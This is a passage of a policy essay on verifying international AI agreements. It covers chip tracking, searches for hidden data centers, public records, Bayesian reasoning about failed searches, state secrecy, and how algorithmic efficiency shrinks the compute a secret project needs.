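If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, because the hidden stock couldn't grow after that. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every new chip is feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced manufacturing machines.

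### The place of open sources in verification proposals

Finding hidden sites gets less attention than monitoring known ones. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include no method of finding hidden sites. Six include satellite surveillance, and five include whistleblower protection.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give public records a minor role. They divide verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that nobody has undeclared chips. They propose six "layers" of evidence. Three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, and are most useful once inspectors know where the chips are. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They class satellite images and open sources as "less robust" supplements.

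| Evidence | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Open sources and satellites | Supplement to the six layers | Worth using to watch construction, but less reliable than tracking chips |
| Power analysis | Meters in known data centers check declared use | Unlikely to reveal a 6 MW cluster |
| Informants | Central to three of the six layers | Likely to be effective for many kinds of violation |
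| Inspections | Support the other methods | Could start immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, governments would install special hardware in data centers and build another data center that both sides trust. They would have to know where a data center is before they could install anything in it.

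Informants can reveal a site that leaves no records, but they too are less likely to expose a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, someone will almost certainly report it within the year. The chance falls to 39% with 100 people and about 10% with 20. Baker and colleagues warn that the real chance depends on how loyal the participants are. A state would probably choose people less likely to talk, and, as at Tarmiya, many workers might not know what they were building.

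Public records seem most useful in this system for checking declarations. If a country declared 50 data centers and its permits and company filings pointed to 55, inspectors could ask about the other five. Records from before an agreement are especially valuable because the people who wrote them had less reason to hide anything, and a government can't recall copies that foreigners have saved. The Federation of American Scientists similarly sees satellite imagery as one of several independent methods, since investigators can't rely on permits and company statements alone.

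### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing is evidence that no secret site exists, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship. If *p* is the probability of a secret site before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would have found it, then:

probability after a failed search = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

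Suppose analysts start with a 20% probability that a country has a secret site, then search and find nothing. If the search had a 50% chance of finding a site if one exists, the probability falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.80), or 11%. If the search had a 90% chance, the probability falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80), or 2.4%.

| Probability before the search | After a failed search, 50% detection | After a failed search, 90% detection |
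|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |

If a search has a 50% chance of finding a secret site and finds nothing, the odds that one exists fall by half. Analysts who thought beforehand that a secret site was as likely as not would still think there was a one in three chance of one. A search with a 90% chance of success would leave them with a 9% chance, which might still be too high for a government that was giving up its own AI projects in return.

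Nobody knows the value of *d* for a site that a state is trying to hide. Epoch AI's 46% coverage is close to the 50% column, but it measures the share of compute researchers found when most owners weren't hiding it. Epoch AI also concentrates on large sites, and 404 Media quotes it as saying that some data centers are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them. For a hidden 10 MW site, the chance of detection from public records alone is probably well below 50%.

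Searching again helps only if the second search could find what the first one missed. For example, half of all possible secret sites might be invisible to public records, and each search might have a 90% chance of finding any of the others. If analysts started with a 20% probability that a secret site exists, the first failed search would reduce it to 12.1% and the second to 11.2%. Repeating the search could never lower it below 11.1%. To get any lower, they would need a different kind of evidence, such as an informant or an inspection.

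Splitting a cluster across several sites doesn't always help a state hide it. Scher and Thiergart consider a project that spreads 100,000 H100s over 20 data centers, and suggest that a state could accept the extra cost if it were around 30%. Each site would be harder to find, but there would be 20 chances to find one. If each site independently had a 10% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be 88%. At 2% each, it would be 33%. In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent, because whatever hid one site would probably hide the others too.

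### If a state closes its records

Public records could miss a secret cluster because a state can exempt its own projects from them, as China does for state secrets. The United States has similar exemptions. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2025), an American think tank, pointed out in advice to the government that environmental law made exceptions for national security and classified information. IFP wanted to speed up AI data centers, not hide them, and the federal rules have since changed, but the same exceptions could keep a project out of the public files.

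The United States secretly approved $9 billion for AI chips and infrastructure for intelligence agencies such as the CIA, according to OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 240 MW of IT power, far more than the 10 MW that searchers might detect at an undisguised site. But the agencies may spread the money over several sites or put the chips in existing buildings, and the reported budget doesn't show where.

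A state trying to hide a cluster may find it hard to close all its records. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* analyzed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military had published over three years, and concluded that the military was acquiring advanced American chips. A large military has to buy from many suppliers and publishes notices to reach them. But this is evidence about routine purchases, and a state could handle one exceptional project more secretly, as several did with their nuclear programs.

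An agreement could also penalize secrecy itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, or as a violation in its own right. A country that withdrew its permit files or refused an inspection would then attract suspicion.

This works less well where a state has legitimate secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist inspections of data centers that run classified networks, so they recommend keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military sites. Without such a rule, inspectors couldn't easily distinguish a country hiding a forbidden cluster from one protecting its ordinary military computers.

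### If a site needs no new power supply

The methods in earlier sections rely heavily on requests for new power, but a state could use a site that already has enough. Grid records would then show only an existing customer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that about 500 data centers had more than 10 MW of power in 2023, and many factories use as much.

Koopmanschap and Barten reply that power and appearance are independent clues. A building that looks ordinary from above may still use too much electricity, or may have unusual cooling even if its electricity use seems normal. This argument is strong if a state overlooks one of the two clues, but weaker if it plans for both. Checking electricity use also requires the utility's help, which a hostile government wouldn't allow.

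Inspections would help because an inspector can see whether a building contains AI chips. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity data centers used in 2024 went to computing other than AI. Inspectors who visited every large data center would spend much of their time in buildings with few or no AI chips, and they would still miss a cluster in a factory. Tracking chips avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the kind of building.

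### If a secret project needs fewer chips

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train an AI model of a given ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this compute falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today could manage with 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is difficult to hide, but searchers would probably miss one of 1,000.

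If the project could also get the latest chips, its power use would fall even faster, by a factor of 4.8 a year (a threefold improvement in algorithms times a 1.6-fold improvement in chip efficiency). A project that needed 100 MW would need only 10 MW after about 18 months. An agreement that kept track of new chips would remove the gain from better chips, but algorithms are much harder to control because people can remember them. Restrictions on research might slow algorithmic improvement, though they would also need monitoring.

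Others would benefit from the same improvements. Scher and Thiergart point out that whoever has the most compute may still have the most capable AI, so a small hidden project could remain far behind. If a state hid a million H100-equivalents when the world had 35 million, and the agreement let monitored compute keep growing 3.3-fold a year, the hidden share would fall from 2.9% to about 0.3% in two years. If the agreement froze or reduced the world's compute instead, the hidden share would stay the same or rise.

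How reassuring this is depends on the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. A hidden project that keeps falling further behind is tolerable if governments mainly fear that a rival will get ahead. But if they fear that any AI above a certain ability could cause a catastrophe, the small project becomes dangerous as soon as it reaches that level, even if others have better AI.

*Introducing Plan A* accepts that time is limited in both cases. It reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a state with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate comes from a scenario rather than a test, and it assumes the agreement lasts and the hidden share is no larger than 1.5%. The essay also argues that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer enforce such an agreement.
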